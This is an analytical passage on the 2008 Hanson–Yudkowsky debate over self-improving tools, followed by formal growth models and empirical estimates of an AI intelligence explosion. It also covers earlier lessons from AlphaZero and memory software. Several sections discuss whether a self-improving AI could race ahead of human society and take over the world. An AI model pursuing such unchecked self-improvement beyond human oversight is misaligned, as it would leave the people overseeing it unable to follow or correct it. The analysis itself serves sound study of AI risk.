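Go players worked out for themselves what to learn from the programs. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues set out to extract ideas from AlphaZero that people did not yet have. AlphaZero is a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, without human games.

AlphaZero has a neural network, which evaluates positions and suggests moves, and a search procedure, which explores what might follow. For any position, the network's internal activity is a long list of numbers. Schut and colleagues assumed that a chess concept corresponds to a direction in the space of these lists. The method had four stages:

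1. For each concept, find the direction with as few non-zero numbers as possible that still satisfies the conditions defining the concept. The conditions can concern a single position or a sequence of moves, so that a concept can stand for a plan.
2. Keep only concepts that contain something present in AlphaZero's games but missing from human games.
3. Keep only concepts that another AI program, which does not know them, can learn and use.
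4. Find chess positions that illustrate each remaining concept, and give them to people as puzzles.

In one of these positions, most players would keep attacking on the king's side of the board by capturing with a rook. AlphaZero instead moves its queen back to the first row to regroup its pieces on the other side. Schut and colleagues describe this as the only plan that keeps its advantage. Strong players know the individual ideas, but AlphaZero combines them in ways that go against usual human principles.

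Four leading grandmasters, including former world champions, tried the puzzles, studied AlphaZero's moves, and then tried to apply what they had seen. They found more of AlphaZero's moves than they had the first time, and their comments suggested that they understood the plans behind the moves.

The experiment shows that people can learn some of the program's knowledge, but four players are too few to say how large the gain is for grandmasters in general. Part of the gain could also come from practice with this type of puzzle, since a grandmaster who has seen several answers may guess that the solution is the move that looks least natural. Shin and colleagues' evidence from tournament games is stronger on this point because those players did not know anyone was testing them. Schut and colleagues add a way of choosing what to teach. A student who copies a program's moves has to guess the idea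 behind them, while the filters are meant to pick out ideas that are both new and learnable.

### Memory software

Spaced-repetition software is designed to produce a gain that users retain. It repeats each question, waiting longer before the next repetition if the user remembered the answer. Psychologists have shown in many experiments that people remember more when they spread out their practice than when they crowd it together.

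The designer Andy Matuschak and the physicist Michael Nielsen built the technique into *Quantum Country*, a free online introduction to quantum computing. Questions appear within the text, and emails later invite the reader to review them. In *How can we develop transformative tools for thought?* (2019), Matuschak and Nielsen claimed that readers could remember almost all of a difficult text for months or years with a modest amount of extra time. Their main measure was the longest gap after which a reader still answered a question correctly, which grew to a month or more for readers who kept up the reviews.

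Those readers chose to continue and were probably keener than those who stopped. Answering a familiar question is also easier than using quantum mechanics to solve a problem. A fair test of the software would assign some readers to review and others to spend the same time rereading or doing exercises, then give everyone new problems.

Matuschak and Nielsen also asked why tools as powerful as numerals or writing appear so rarely. One reason they gave is that a new way of representing ideas can be expensive to find and cheap to copy, so a company that pays for the research may lose most of the benefit to its rivals. They also argued that a good tool for a subject has to come from people who do serious original work in that subject and are also excellent designers, and that ordinary product development in technology companies won't produce deep enough insight. Engelbart's laboratory fits both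 explanations fairly well. Its members designed tools for their own daily work, and other companies made most of the money from the mouse.

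## The 2008 debate over self-improving tools

In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

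His argument gives a reason to expect improvement to continue without people, but it doesn't establish how fast. Suppose a machine designs a successor 10 per cent better than itself, the successor designs one 5 per cent better, the next gain is 2.5 per cent, and the gains keep halving. Every machine is better than the one before it, but none is as much as 22 per cent better than the first. An explosion requires gains that don't shrink like this, and we can't tell from Good's definition whether they would.

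In November 2008 the economist Robin Hanson was debating the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expected that an AI would at some point improve itself far beyond human ability within weeks or hours. They called this "foom". For evidence, Hanson looked at the history of Engelbart's laboratory, where people had used their own tools to improve those tools. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints the blog posts from the debate with some of the comments.

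### UberTool

Hanson began with tools in general, saying that one tool "aids" another if people use it when improving the other. These relations can form loops. For example, chips run the design programs that engineers use to make better chips. When a loop is short and the aid is strong, its tools may improve together very quickly, which Hanson called a storm of mutual improvement. He thought such storms usually end soon, and that no more than three in human history had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

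He then asked readers to imagine that they were venture capitalists considering a proposal from a company called UberTool. The company has found a set of tools that aid one another unusually well. It might sell a few minor patents, but it will keep its main improvements to itself and use them to make its own toolmakers more productive. It will stay secluded until its costs are low enough for it to enter and dominate most industries. With so much to gain, even a tiny chance of success might justify investing. Hanson asked what would persuade an investor that the chance was even that large.

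Yudkowsky commented that UberTool would need an innovation on the scale of animal or human brains, and that farming was too low a standard. He added that he would distrust an UberTool that talked about return on investment, because people who really believed in such a plan wouldn't act that way.

### Engelbart as the best candidate

The next day Hanson named Engelbart as the person who had come closest to trying such a plan. Engelbart had recognized early that computer tools could improve one another in tighter loops than most tools could. He had also foreseen those tools in detail and led a skilled team that worked on them for years. Hanson noted that Engelbart never claimed his team might take over the world, but asked what odds of that would have been reasonable.

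In his follow-up post, *Friendly Teams*, Hanson wrote that Engelbart's team "didn't come remotely close to displacing much of anything", and that its tools did not seem to have made it radically productive, even at improving those tools. He doubted that the team had failed for lack of a few ideas. He thought it would have made little difference if Engelbart had travelled forward in time and seen a demonstration of modern software, because most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few large ones, and the small ones usually accumulate from a large community of builders and users.

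This explanation fits NLS's failure to compete with simpler mail programs. Even someone who had seen modern email would have had to learn which features people on the network would use and which would annoy them.

Some people feared that a small team of AI minds, or even a single one, could rapidly improve itself and take over the world. Hanson ended by asking what made that more plausible than UberTool.

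Hanson also listed conditions that affect how far one competitor can get ahead of the rest. A winner gains more if a few crucial design choices matter most, or if each win makes the next one easier. It gains less if information leaks, if competitors share standards, or if they need supplies from one another. He thought leaks had kept the first farmers and the first industrialists from getting as far ahead as the earliest forms of life, which seem to have eliminated all their rivals. Yudkowsky accepted the list and added "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its further work. He thought recursivity and the way earlier wins help with later ones explained why human brains took over and Engelbart did not. Hanson replied that he did not see why AIs should accumulate more advantage than human teams with tools.

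### The feedback factor

Yudkowsky borrowed his measure of feedback, the factor *k*, from nuclear physics. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, some of which split other atoms. *k* is the average number of neutrons from one fission that cause another. On 2 December 1942, Enrico Fermi's team at the University of Chicago ran the first self-sustaining reactor, with a *k* of 1.0006. The number of neutrons doubled every two minutes, or about every 1,155 rounds of fission. With a *k* of 0.9994, it would have halved in about as many rounds. A tiny change in the reactor can therefore determine whether the reaction grows or dies out.

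To apply this to self-improvement, Yudkowsky used the example of a compiler that can make programs, including itself, run faster. Ordinarily it would speed itself up only once, because the faster version would still make the same changes to a program. But if the compiler normally runs out of time before trying every possible change, a version that runs 20 per cent faster can try more of them. If the gains simply add up, which he called unrealistic, the second round brings the total to 24 per cent, the third to 24.8, and the total never passes 25. Each improvement is a fifth of the one before, so *k* is 0.2.

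In general, if the first improvement is *g* and *k* is constant, the total is

*g* + *gk* + *gk*² + ... = *g* / (1 − *k*), when *k* is below 1.

When *k* is 1 or more, the total has no limit. The table starts each series with a 20 per cent improvement and adds the later gains in the same way.

| *k* | Total gain after 3 rounds (%) | After 10 rounds (%) | After 50 rounds (%) | Limit (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
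| 0.2 | 24.8 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 25 |
| 0.5 | 35.0 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 40 |
| 0.9 | 54.2 | 130 | 199 | 200 |
| 1.0 | 60.0 | 200 | 1,000 | None |
| 1.1 | 66.2 | 319 | 23,278 | None |

A *k* below 1 rules out an explosion but not a large gain. At 0.9, the process eventually triples its users' productivity. The early rounds are also a poor guide to the later ones. After three rounds, a team with a *k* of 0.9 has gained 54 per cent and a team with a *k* of 1.1 has gained 66 per cent, a difference that an observer could easily miss.

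Yudkowsky called the comparison with uranium inexact, because a programmer cannot keep applying the same improvement to the same line of code. Each round needs a new idea, so *k* may change as the easy ideas run out or as a new discovery makes many others possible.

### Hidden mental labour

Yudkowsky wrote that when he first saw Engelbart proposed as an UberTool, he thought, "What on Earth? With a mouse?" After reading the opening parts of the 1962 report, he could see why Hanson had chosen him. He published his main reply on 26 November. It depends on a claim about how people think:

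1. Brains do most of their work through processes that people can't observe in themselves. Anyone can notice the word "apple", but nobody can watch their visual cortex work out how an apple would look upside down.
2. People therefore overestimate how much of a mental task consists of the steps they can see, such as typing a sentence or moving a paragraph.
3. Suppose Engelbart overestimated tenfold how much of the labour of writing goes into struggling with a typewriter. An expected improvement of 20 per cent then becomes 2 per cent, because a text editor doesn't help anyone think of good sentences and arguments.
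4. Inventing better tools depends heavily on this hidden work, so little of the improvement returns to toolmaking. Yudkowsky put *k* at "way less than 1".

The formula for speed-ups gives nearly the same numbers if the hidden work is treated as the share of time that the tool doesn't reduce. If struggling with the typewriter takes a sixth of the writer's time, a tool that eliminates the struggle makes the writer 20 per cent faster. If it takes only a sixtieth, the gain is 1.7 per cent.

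Yudkowsky also thought that Engelbart had imagined everyone using computers as Engelbart would. His example was the shutdown menu in Windows Vista. Forty-three people at Microsoft had some say in it, and more than a year of debate produced a couple of hundred lines of code and an unimpressive menu. He wrote that no software could turn an average user into an Engelbart, and thought that doing so would probably require rewiring the brain directly.

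He admitted that he was reading a lot into a single paper. Engelbart had not predicted a 20 per cent gain, and he expected the largest benefits to come from reorganizing a person's whole way of working, not from saving keystrokes. The evidence on word processors mostly supports Yudkowsky, since students with good editing tools wrote somewhat better but largely made small changes. Licklider's log of his own time supports Engelbart, because he spent about 85 per cent of it on preparation that a computer might do. But Licklider could record only the activities he was aware of, so if Yudkowsky is right, the log would omit the hidden work.

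The claim that no interface can reach the hidden part is too strong. Go professionals seem to have learned better judgement from superhuman programs using only what appeared on a screen. But that gain was confined to one game, and it doesn't show that a screen can make someone a more inventive engineer.

Hanson objected to an earlier version of the argument, in which Yudkowsky supposed that a computer gives its user a 10 per cent advantage. He asked whether Yudkowsky thought that an office worker with modern computer tools was only 10 per cent more productive than one with 1950 tools, even at creating better computer tools. Yudkowsky answered that he had been trying to be generous, and that computers obviously help far more with some problems, such as difficult integrals. He argued that the important factor was how much of the improvement people could reinvest in making further tools. A 50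 per cent rise in office productivity, he suggested, might be a one-time gain, like that of a compiler that speeds itself up once.

The distinction is sound, but it doesn't fully answer Hanson, whose question included toolmaking. Yudkowsky agreed that people use programming languages to write better ones. He doubted that computer science would be far behind if nobody had invented the mouse, though he said he did not know. The mouse is a weak test, since programmers could do without it much more easily than without compilers.

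### A small group in a large world

Yudkowsky gave a further reason why Engelbart could not have outrun the rest of the world even if he had kept his tools secret. Suppose a company raises its productivity by 50 per cent, which leads to a further 10 per cent and then a further 1 per cent. Altogether,

1.5 × 1.1 × 1.01 ≈ 1.67,

so the company becomes about two-thirds more productive. But the world outside has a thousand times as many brains. If progress depends on the number of people and their productivity, the company now does 1.67 units of work for every 1,000 that others do, instead of 1. It has a good business, but no prospect of overtaking everyone else.

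The company also gets most of its technology from other people. Engelbart's team bought its computers and electricity, and improved neither. Yudkowsky supposed that a group creates only 1 per cent of the progress it uses. A 50 per cent improvement in its own work then speeds up its overall progress by only half a per cent:

0.99 + (0.01 × 1.5) = 1.005.

He thought such a small gain would easily disappear in the noise, because the obstacles that companies and universities routinely put in front of their scientists have a much larger effect.

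The same dependence weakens feedback. In a hypothetical case, one unit of improvement would produce three more if the group could apply it to all the progress it relies on. If the group makes only 1 per cent of that progress, its effective *k* is 0.03. To reach 1, it would have to do a third of the work itself. Yudkowsky thought that a small group would have to do more of the work itself to pull ahead, but that this would not be enough. He wrote that even if Engelbart had made his own chips and electricity, using computers to build computers would not have given him enough of an advantage to keep *k* above 1.

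Yudkowsky chose his figures to illustrate the arithmetic, including the 20 and 2 per cent, the series of 50, 10 and 1, the 1 per cent share, and the thousand outside brains for each one inside. Nobody had measured how much faster Engelbart's team worked because of NLS, or what share of its progress the team itself produced. Hanson's figure of thousands of small insights is also a judgement, not a count. The arithmetic shows that a group could make large improvements and still fall far short of UberTool, but it doesn't show that Engelbart's actual figures were close to Yudkowsky's.

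### Recursion as an equation

By early December the two men were arguing over what "recursion" meant. Yudkowsky used it for a change in how something grows. Start with a quantity *y* that depends on time *t*:

*y* = *F*(*t*)

Then make its rate of growth depend on the amount already accumulated:

d*y*/d*t* = *F*(*y*)

*Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky's post of 5 December, gives the example of a friend who earns $100,000 a year and buys a $10,000 bond that pays $500 a year. If the friend spends the interest, his total earnings after *t* years are $100,500 × *t* instead of $100,000 × *t*, a slightly steeper straight line. If he keeps reinvesting the interest, his savings grow exponentially. The post proposes giving him an extra $10,000 to find out which is happening. If he habitually invests half of any money he finds, his future income rises. If he invests a fixed $100 a year, the extra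 money changes nothing in the long run.

By this test, Engelbart had made a few improvements, but they helped too little to produce many more. Yudkowsky thought a self-improving AI would be different. Natural selection produced the human brain, and people then developed science and technology, but they did not use these to redesign their brains. An AI that wrote a better method for storing memories could install it and use it in all its later work. He expected such a process either to stop almost at once or to speed up beyond what people could follow, since only a narrow range of diminishing returns would keep its growth between those extremes.

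Hanson objected that if "recursive" means that growth accelerates, nobody yet knows which systems are recursive. If it means only that several factors help one another grow, many ordinary processes are recursive, and their growth need not accelerate. He also called the equation "extremely stark" because it left out the usual items in even the simplest standard growth models, such as the number of workers and the stock of equipment. If machines improve but researchers and laboratories stay scarce, the machines' rate of improvement may not rise as *F*(*y*) suggests.

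Comparing the two equations also poses a mathematical problem. In the first, *F* gives the amount of something, and in the second it gives a rate of growth, so changing the equation can itself create growth. For example, *y* = √*t* reaches 10 when *t* is 100. The recursive version, d*y*/d*t* = √*y*, started just above zero, leads to roughly *y* = *t*²/4, or 2,500 at the same time. The square root has sublinear returns, yet its recursive version is much faster in the long run, contrary to Yudkowsky's claim in the comments that the recursive version will be slower than the original when returns are "sublinear". The recursive formula makes sense where *F* does set the pace of the work, which someone has to show in each case.

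Hanson also asked how Engelbart could be "not recursive enough" if an equation either has recursion or lacks it. Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's improvements had not sped up his engineering enough to produce sufficient further improvements. That is a claim about strength, and therefore about *k*, which neither of them estimated from data. Yudkowsky also complained that economists mostly leave the source of innovations unexplained, but he withdrew the remark after Hanson and another commenter pointed him to a literature on that question. Later researchers used models from that literature to study self-improving AI.

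### The dispute about Intel

One commenter, Tim Tyler, argued that computing already contained a loop of this kind, because engineers use computers to design chips. Yudkowsky tested the claim with a thought experiment about Intel and Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. He took the doubling time to be 18 months, and guessed that it might rise to 19 if Intel's engineers had to use computers from 1998, or fall to 17 if they received computers from 2018 in sealed boxes. He had never worked at Intel, and he invited corrections from anyone who had.

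A former Intel employee who signed as Jed took up the invitation. He had spent two years in process engineering, which develops ways to manufacture chips, and ran the AI laboratory there. He wrote that more computing power led to faster progress, probably in close to direct proportion, and that the effect was not small. When engineers shrink a design, its electrical behaviour changes in ways they can't entirely predict, so they use simulations to find the best version. They could not simply replace fast processors with many slow ones, because it is difficult to write software that uses large numbers of processors well.

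Yudkowsky asked for an estimate of the effect on Moore's law. Jed guessed that with computers from ten years in the future, Intel could design chips hundreds of times faster. He conservatively assumed that manufacturing would progress at the same rate as before, because it depends on physical experiments, many of which faster computers can't speed up. Since manufacturing limits how many transistors fit on a chip, Intel would mainly use the extra computing power to try more radical designs.

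Jed corrected Yudkowsky's reasoning more than his numbers. Computers mattered far more to Intel's work than Yudkowsky had supposed, but on Jed's cautious assumption the number of transistors would double no faster, whereas Yudkowsky had allowed a month's difference. If designing a chip and developing its manufacture each took half the total time, and one had to follow the other, making design hundreds of times faster would not quite double the overall pace. Jed added that Moore's law itself would speed up if manufacturing progress also depended on computing power, which he called "a very big 'if'".

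Yudkowsky thanked Jed and said he'd had no idea that Intel depended so heavily on physical simulation. But individual processors had stopped getting faster, and Intel was putting several on each chip instead. If Intel depended on fast single processors, he asked, shouldn't Moore's law now slow down? Jed thought Intel could keep up for most purposes, since programmers had learned to spread well-structured calculations over dozens of processors. Other readers were not convinced. One pointed out that parallel software would have to improve at just the right rate to keep Moore's law steady, which seemed an unlikely coincidence if computing power were the main bottleneck. Another reader later replied that it was no coincidence, because Moore's law was a business plan that the whole industry worked to meet.

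Jed also mentioned that the time to design a chip had stayed about the same while chips became hundreds of times more complex. Designers used the extra computing power to cope with harder designs. A strong loop could plausibly produce steady growth in this way, because each generation of tools helps a great deal with a task that has become much harder.

For contrast, *Sustained Strong Recursion* describes chip engineers who are themselves programs running on their own chips. Computers double in speed after 18 months. The engineers then think twice as fast, so their next 18 months of work take nine calendar months, and the following round takes four and a half. The intervals add up to 36 months, when speed in the model becomes infinite. Yudkowsky said physical limits would prevent this and the scenario was not realistic. He wanted to distinguish engineers who use computers from engineers who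 run on them. If both groups received chips six doublings ahead of their own, the simulated engineers would immediately work 64 times as fast, while Intel's human engineers would get better simulations but think no faster.

### Was computing itself the UberTool?

Several readers thought Hanson was wrong to judge Engelbart's idea by what happened to Engelbart's team. The team broke up, but computers spread everywhere, and people used each generation to build the next. One reader wrote that Engelbart had "pretty much" succeeded, though not alone, since nobody could put two billion transistors on a chip without using existing high-end chips. On this view, UberTool exists as the computer industry together with everyone who uses its products.

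Yudkowsky agreed with part of this. He wrote that computer mice had taken over the world, but in a broad, slow process that blended into ordinary economic growth. He also granted that humanity was in a "foom" compared with the rest of the biosphere. His concern was whether one AI could become that much faster than human society, and he suggested reserving "foom" for things that are fast compared with the people using the word.

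If the whole industry counts as UberTool, Engelbart's belief that better computers would help people build better computers holds up, but the business plan still fails, because UberTool's investors were supposed to profit from keeping the improvements inside one company. This view also supports Hanson's account of where improvements come from, since the industry advanced through the work of many companies and users, including the people who left Engelbart for Xerox. And the gains in chips did not fully carry over to human work, as Brooks had observed of programmers.

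### Two inferences from one laboratory

Hanson inferred that if a talented team with a long head start and tools well suited to improving one another could not race ahead of the world, investors should be sceptical of the next team that expects to. He also could not recall any small team that had gained sudden power from rapidly improving tools. Engelbart's laboratory is weak evidence because it is a single case, especially since it lost its funding and several of its best people for partly organizational reasons. But even with better management, the team would still have needed outside suppliers, and it could not have discovered every useful detail by itself or stopped others from copying its best ideas.

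An AI company faces the same obstacles as long as it depends on other people's chips, electricity and research. Yudkowsky conceded that a group can build on its own improvements only in the work it does itself, but he disagreed with Hanson about whether an AI would stay dependent on others. One of Hanson's readers argued that a computer mouse left alone overnight would not produce a new operating system, because writing one also takes skilled people, money and factories. A self-improving AI, in the reader's view, would need only itself to produce its successor. Hanson asked in reply why such an AI should be so much more independent than a self-improving team with tools.

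Yudkowsky inferred that Engelbart's failure is little evidence about a system that can change its own thinking. NLS did not change the human brain, the central part of the improvement loop, so the laboratory never tested what happens when improvements reach that part. The inference is correct, but it only removes a piece of evidence against an intelligence explosion and adds none in favour.

The closest test in the debate was Eurisko, a program that the computer scientist Douglas Lenat wrote around 1980. It solved problems with rules of thumb and could use them to rewrite its rules, including the ones that did the rewriting. With Lenat helping to remove bad rules, it became champion of a war game called Traveller without having played a human before. Then its improvements led to fewer and fewer new ones, and it stopped making progress. Yudkowsky called Eurisko more recursive than either humans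 or natural selection, so by his own account the ability to change one's own methods is not enough for runaway improvement.

He blamed Eurisko's lack of insight, meaning general knowledge that makes a whole range of problems easier at once. He thought human programmers would have to keep improving an AI until it could find such insights itself, and that its improvements would start to build on one another only then. He pointed to human evolution as evidence that better minds need not become ever harder to design. Human brains are only about three times as large as expected for a primate of our size, and natural selection produced them from much simpler brains without visibly slowing down.

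Hanson drew nearly the opposite lesson from Eurisko. Lenat's own explanation for its failure had led him to spend years collecting everyday knowledge in a project called Cyc. Hanson found that explanation plausible and complained that Yudkowsky had ignored it. Hanson compared minds to cities, whose many parts depend on one another so closely that gradual changes usually work better than a complete redesign. If most of a mind's ability consists of a vast stock of useful details, an AI that can rewrite its own code still has to acquire them, and will do so faster by sharing with others than by working alone.

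## Formal models of self-reinforcing improvement, 2013 to 2026

In 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about how strongly improvements in intelligence would feed back into further improvement, but they had no way to estimate it. Researchers have since reduced much of that dispute to the values of a few parameters, and by 2025 they were estimating some of these from data on AI research. Their equations apply to people with tools as well as to machines, so they also help explain why very useful tools need not lead to runaway improvement.

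### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

A programmer who spends a month writing a better compiler is investing thought in a tool for thinking. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, asked what such investments would return if an AI made them in its own hardware and software. He called this quantity the returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning the extra mental work an agent can do after putting mental work into larger brains, faster brains or better designs for minds. He sketched three possibilities, using the feedback factor *k* from the 2008 debate:

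- **Fizzle** (*k* below 1). Each further gain costs far more work than the last, and millions of artificial geniuses achieve little more than one.
- **Combustion** (*k* slightly above 1). AI systems join the world economy as one more source of progress. Growth speeds up gradually, and people have some chance to react. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson.
- **Explosion** (*k* far above 1). An AI improves itself much faster than the surrounding economy grows.

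In one scenario in which self-improvement fizzles out, returns grow only with the logarithm of the work invested. If 1,000 units of work produce a gain of ln(1,000), or 6.908 units, reinvesting that gain raises it to just 6.915, and later rounds add almost nothing. Yudkowsky argued for an intelligence explosion by repeating a short version of his 2008 argument that human evolution did not slow down as brains improved. He called this version "incredibly oversimplified".

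He also returned to Fermi's reactor, where the delay between rounds mattered as much as *k*. About 0.6 per cent of the neutrons emerged late, from the fragments of split atoms. Without these late neutrons, *k* would have been 0.9946, so the reaction needed them to grow, and it took two minutes to double. If *k* had been 1.0006 without them, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second. The AI in Yudkowsky's explosion can also reinvest with little delay, by rewriting its software or getting access to more computers, without waiting for new chip factories.

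He wanted each side to write down its curve of returns and say which historical observations would refute it. He left that work as an open problem.

### The growth equation

Many later researchers took their curve from economics, where Charles Jones had published a model of technological growth in 1995. In a common form,

d*A*/d*t* = *c* *R*^λ *A*^(1 − β)

Here *A* is the level of technology, *R* is research effort and *c* is a constant. The exponent λ is the return to effort. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the pace, but if λ is 0.75, it raises the pace only 1.68 times, because researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent β is the rate at which ideas get harder to find. Its effect is clearer after dividing both sides by *A*, which gives the growth rate:

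growth rate = *c* *R*^λ *A*^(−β)

Suppose β is 0.5 and a team improves its technology by 20 per cent a year. Once the technology is four times as good, the same team will improve it by only 10 per cent a year.

Now suppose that AI systems do all the research, and that software twice as efficient lets the same computers run twice as many of them. Research effort then grows in proportion to *A*, and with that proportion absorbed into *c*,

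growth rate = *c* *A*^(λ − β)

Progress accelerates if λ/β is greater than 1. If the ratio is 1.5, a permanent doubling of research effort speeds up growth until the technology has doubled one and a half times, after which growth returns to its old rate. When the technology is itself the research workforce, each doubling of research effort therefore produces another one and a half doublings.

The ratio therefore plays much the same role as *k*. The one difference is that a series of gains with a *k* below 1 approaches a limit, while technology in the growth equation with a ratio below 1 keeps improving forever at a falling percentage rate, because the research never stops.

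The philosopher David Thorstad has objected to predictions of an intelligence explosion, arguing that research usually meets diminishing returns. The equation already includes diminishing returns, since any β above zero makes ideas harder to find, so the objection succeeds only if β is at least as large as λ. Evidence that ideas are getting harder to find therefore can't settle the matter without an estimate of how much harder. In a hypothetical chip industry, the workforce doubles four times while chip density doubles 20 times at a steady pace. By the end, each doubling of density needs 16 times as many people as it did at the start, but the industry has still achieved five doublings of density for each doubling of its workforce, far above the threshold of one.

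Ord (2026) notes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that intelligence is hard to put on a scale, so recent models often let *A* in the equation stand for computing efficiency. These models therefore describe an explosion in the amount of AI labour and leave out any gain from AI that thinks better.

### What a tool does to growth

For people with tools, research effort does not grow in proportion to technology. Suppose tools can speed up half of research work and people have to do the other half at the old pace. Effort can then at most double, however good the tools become. If λ is 0.75 and β is 0.5, and the tools come close to that limit straight away, the growth rate rises by 68 per cent. Effort then stays flat while ideas keep getting harder to find. By the time technology is 2.8 times as good as when the tools arrived, growth has returned to its old rate and is still falling,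 though people keep the technology they gained.

Machines may also replace people by degrees. A simple way to write this is

*R* = *H*^(1 − *a*) *A*^*a*

where *H* is a fixed amount of human effort and *a* measures how far machine effort can substitute for it. At *a* = 0.3, making the technology 1 per cent better raises research effort by about 0.3 per cent. Putting this into the growth equation turns the condition for acceleration into *a*λ/β above 1. The table keeps λ at 0.75 and β at 0.5, so λ/β is 1.5 in every row.

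| Degree of substitution (*a*) | *a*λ/β | Growth rate once technology is 1,000 times better (starting rate = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.03 |
| 0.3 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| 2/3 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 5.6 |

The process is damped when *a* is 0.3 and accelerates when *a* is 0.8, although ideas are equally hard to find in both cases. The degree of substitution determines the outcome because better technology speeds up research only through the part of the work that machines do. When λ/β is 1.5, *a* must reach two-thirds before growth speeds up.

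In these terms, Yudkowsky's claim that a text editor leaves most mental work untouched means that *a* was small. If he was right, Engelbart's laboratory would have failed to take off no matter how high the returns to research were. The history of human tools may therefore provide much evidence about *a* but very little about λ/β, a ratio that would matter much more if machines did most of the research.

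### Weak links

The formula for partial substitution favors machines because it assumes that enough machine effort can always make up for a fixed number of people, so research effort has no ceiling. Jones, whose model supplied the growth equation, is also a leading source of the opposing argument that some tasks, which he calls weak links, hold back everything else. For example, if an AI can write a thousand experiments an hour but a person has to approve each one, writing them faster soon stops helping.

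Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, calculates how high the ceiling is. Let *u* be the untouched share, here the fraction of research tasks that only people can do, and let σ describe how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. At σ = 0 it can't, and as σ approaches 1 it becomes much easier. With unlimited machine effort on the other tasks, total research effort can reach at most

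*H* × (1/*u*)^(1/(1 − σ))

At σ = 0, this is the limit from Amdahl's law. The table gives the ceiling as a multiple of what the people could do alone.

| Untouched share | σ = 0 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 4 | 5.9 |
| 10% | 10 | 100 | 366 |
| 1% | 100 | 10,000 | about 134,000 |

Tadepalli uses 0.61 as a main estimate of σ, borrowed from another model of automation, and considers values from 0 to 0.83. If a tenth of the work is untouched, the limit is tenfold when σ is 0 and several hundredfold when σ is 0.61. Nobody has measured σ well for AI research.

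If the share of the work that tools can't speed up stops falling at 10 per cent, growth eventually fades, just as it did when tools could speed up only half the work. But growth can keep accelerating without that share reaching zero. In Tadepalli's model, people always do some of the research, and an explosion is possible if their share shrinks fast enough. The force of Jones's objection therefore depends on how fast automation proceeds.

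### Estimates from software research

Under steady growth, λ/β equals the growth rate of technology divided by the growth rate of research effort, so researchers can estimate the ratio without knowing either exponent. Eth and Davidson estimated it for AI software in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), measuring effort by the number of human researchers. They found that the ratio was probably above 1, meaning that software was improving faster than research effort was growing. A ratio above 1 would allow a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI software at an accelerating rate without additional computers.

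Tadepalli collects this and other estimates, including those of Davidson and Houlden, Erdil and colleagues, and Ho and Whitfill, alongside a new one.

| Estimate | What it covers | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | AI software | – | 1–4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
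| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Tadepalli | Running AI models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Most of the central values are above 1, but four of the six ranges extend below it. The evidence favours returns near or above the threshold but does not rule out lower returns.

Counting only researchers may also make the ratio too high, because AI companies acquired more computers for experiments while they were hiring. If half of the past improvement came from the extra computing, a measured return of 2 leaves a return of 1 for the researchers. Adding AI researchers without adding computers would then help less than the historical record suggests.

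Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu studied this possible bottleneck by estimating how well research labour can replace computing power in research. According to Tadepalli, the estimates range from no substitution to fairly easy substitution. If there is none, a million AI researchers sharing today's computers would get hardly any more done than today's staff, because computing power would limit software research. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) lists limits on data and on computing power for experiments among the things that may slow software progress.

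Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms have historically made experiments and training runs (the long computations that produce a model) more efficient. As software improved, the same computers could run more and more experiments, which would ease the bottleneck. The reply is reasonable, but it holds only if efficiency gains outpace the growing demand for experiments. If each new idea takes more tests to find, or a larger model to test it on, those gains may only keep research moving at its present speed.

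Even a ratio above 1 is not enough to predict how far an explosion would go before it ran out of improvements. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Houlden guessed that there was about a 60 per cent chance of compressing more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20 per cent chance of compressing more than ten years into the same period. They defined a year of progress by recent rates, which include gains from additional computing, but the explosion would have to produce the same progress from software alone.

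### Two conditions instead of one

Tadepalli points out that if *A* is an amount of labour, enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. To avoid this odd result, Tadepalli separates progress in capability from progress in efficiency. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much work a given amount of computing power produces on those tasks.

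An explosion needs both kinds of progress, in efficiency and in capability, to have a return above 1. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that only people can do become the bottleneck. Improving capability alone means the same computers have to cover more and more tasks.

Tadepalli estimates that efficiency, the work done per unit of computing, has grown about 2.5-fold a year, while research staff has grown about 2.4-fold. These estimates give a return of 1.07, barely over the threshold.

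Capability is harder to measure, because nobody has a complete list of AI research tasks. Tadepalli starts from measurements by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model completes with 50 per cent success, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. This horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46 per cent of the growth to better software. Each doubling automates about 60 per cent of the work still left to people if a model can do every task up to some length and none beyond it, and if long tasks are about as common in AI research as in METR's tests. On these assumptions, the return on capability is 3.45.

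I would put less weight on the capability figure. METR chose its tasks to test AI systems, so they may differ in length from real research tasks, and a short task can still require judgement that AI lacks. Tadepalli allows for a wide range of values, which gives an interval of 0.60 to 8.22.

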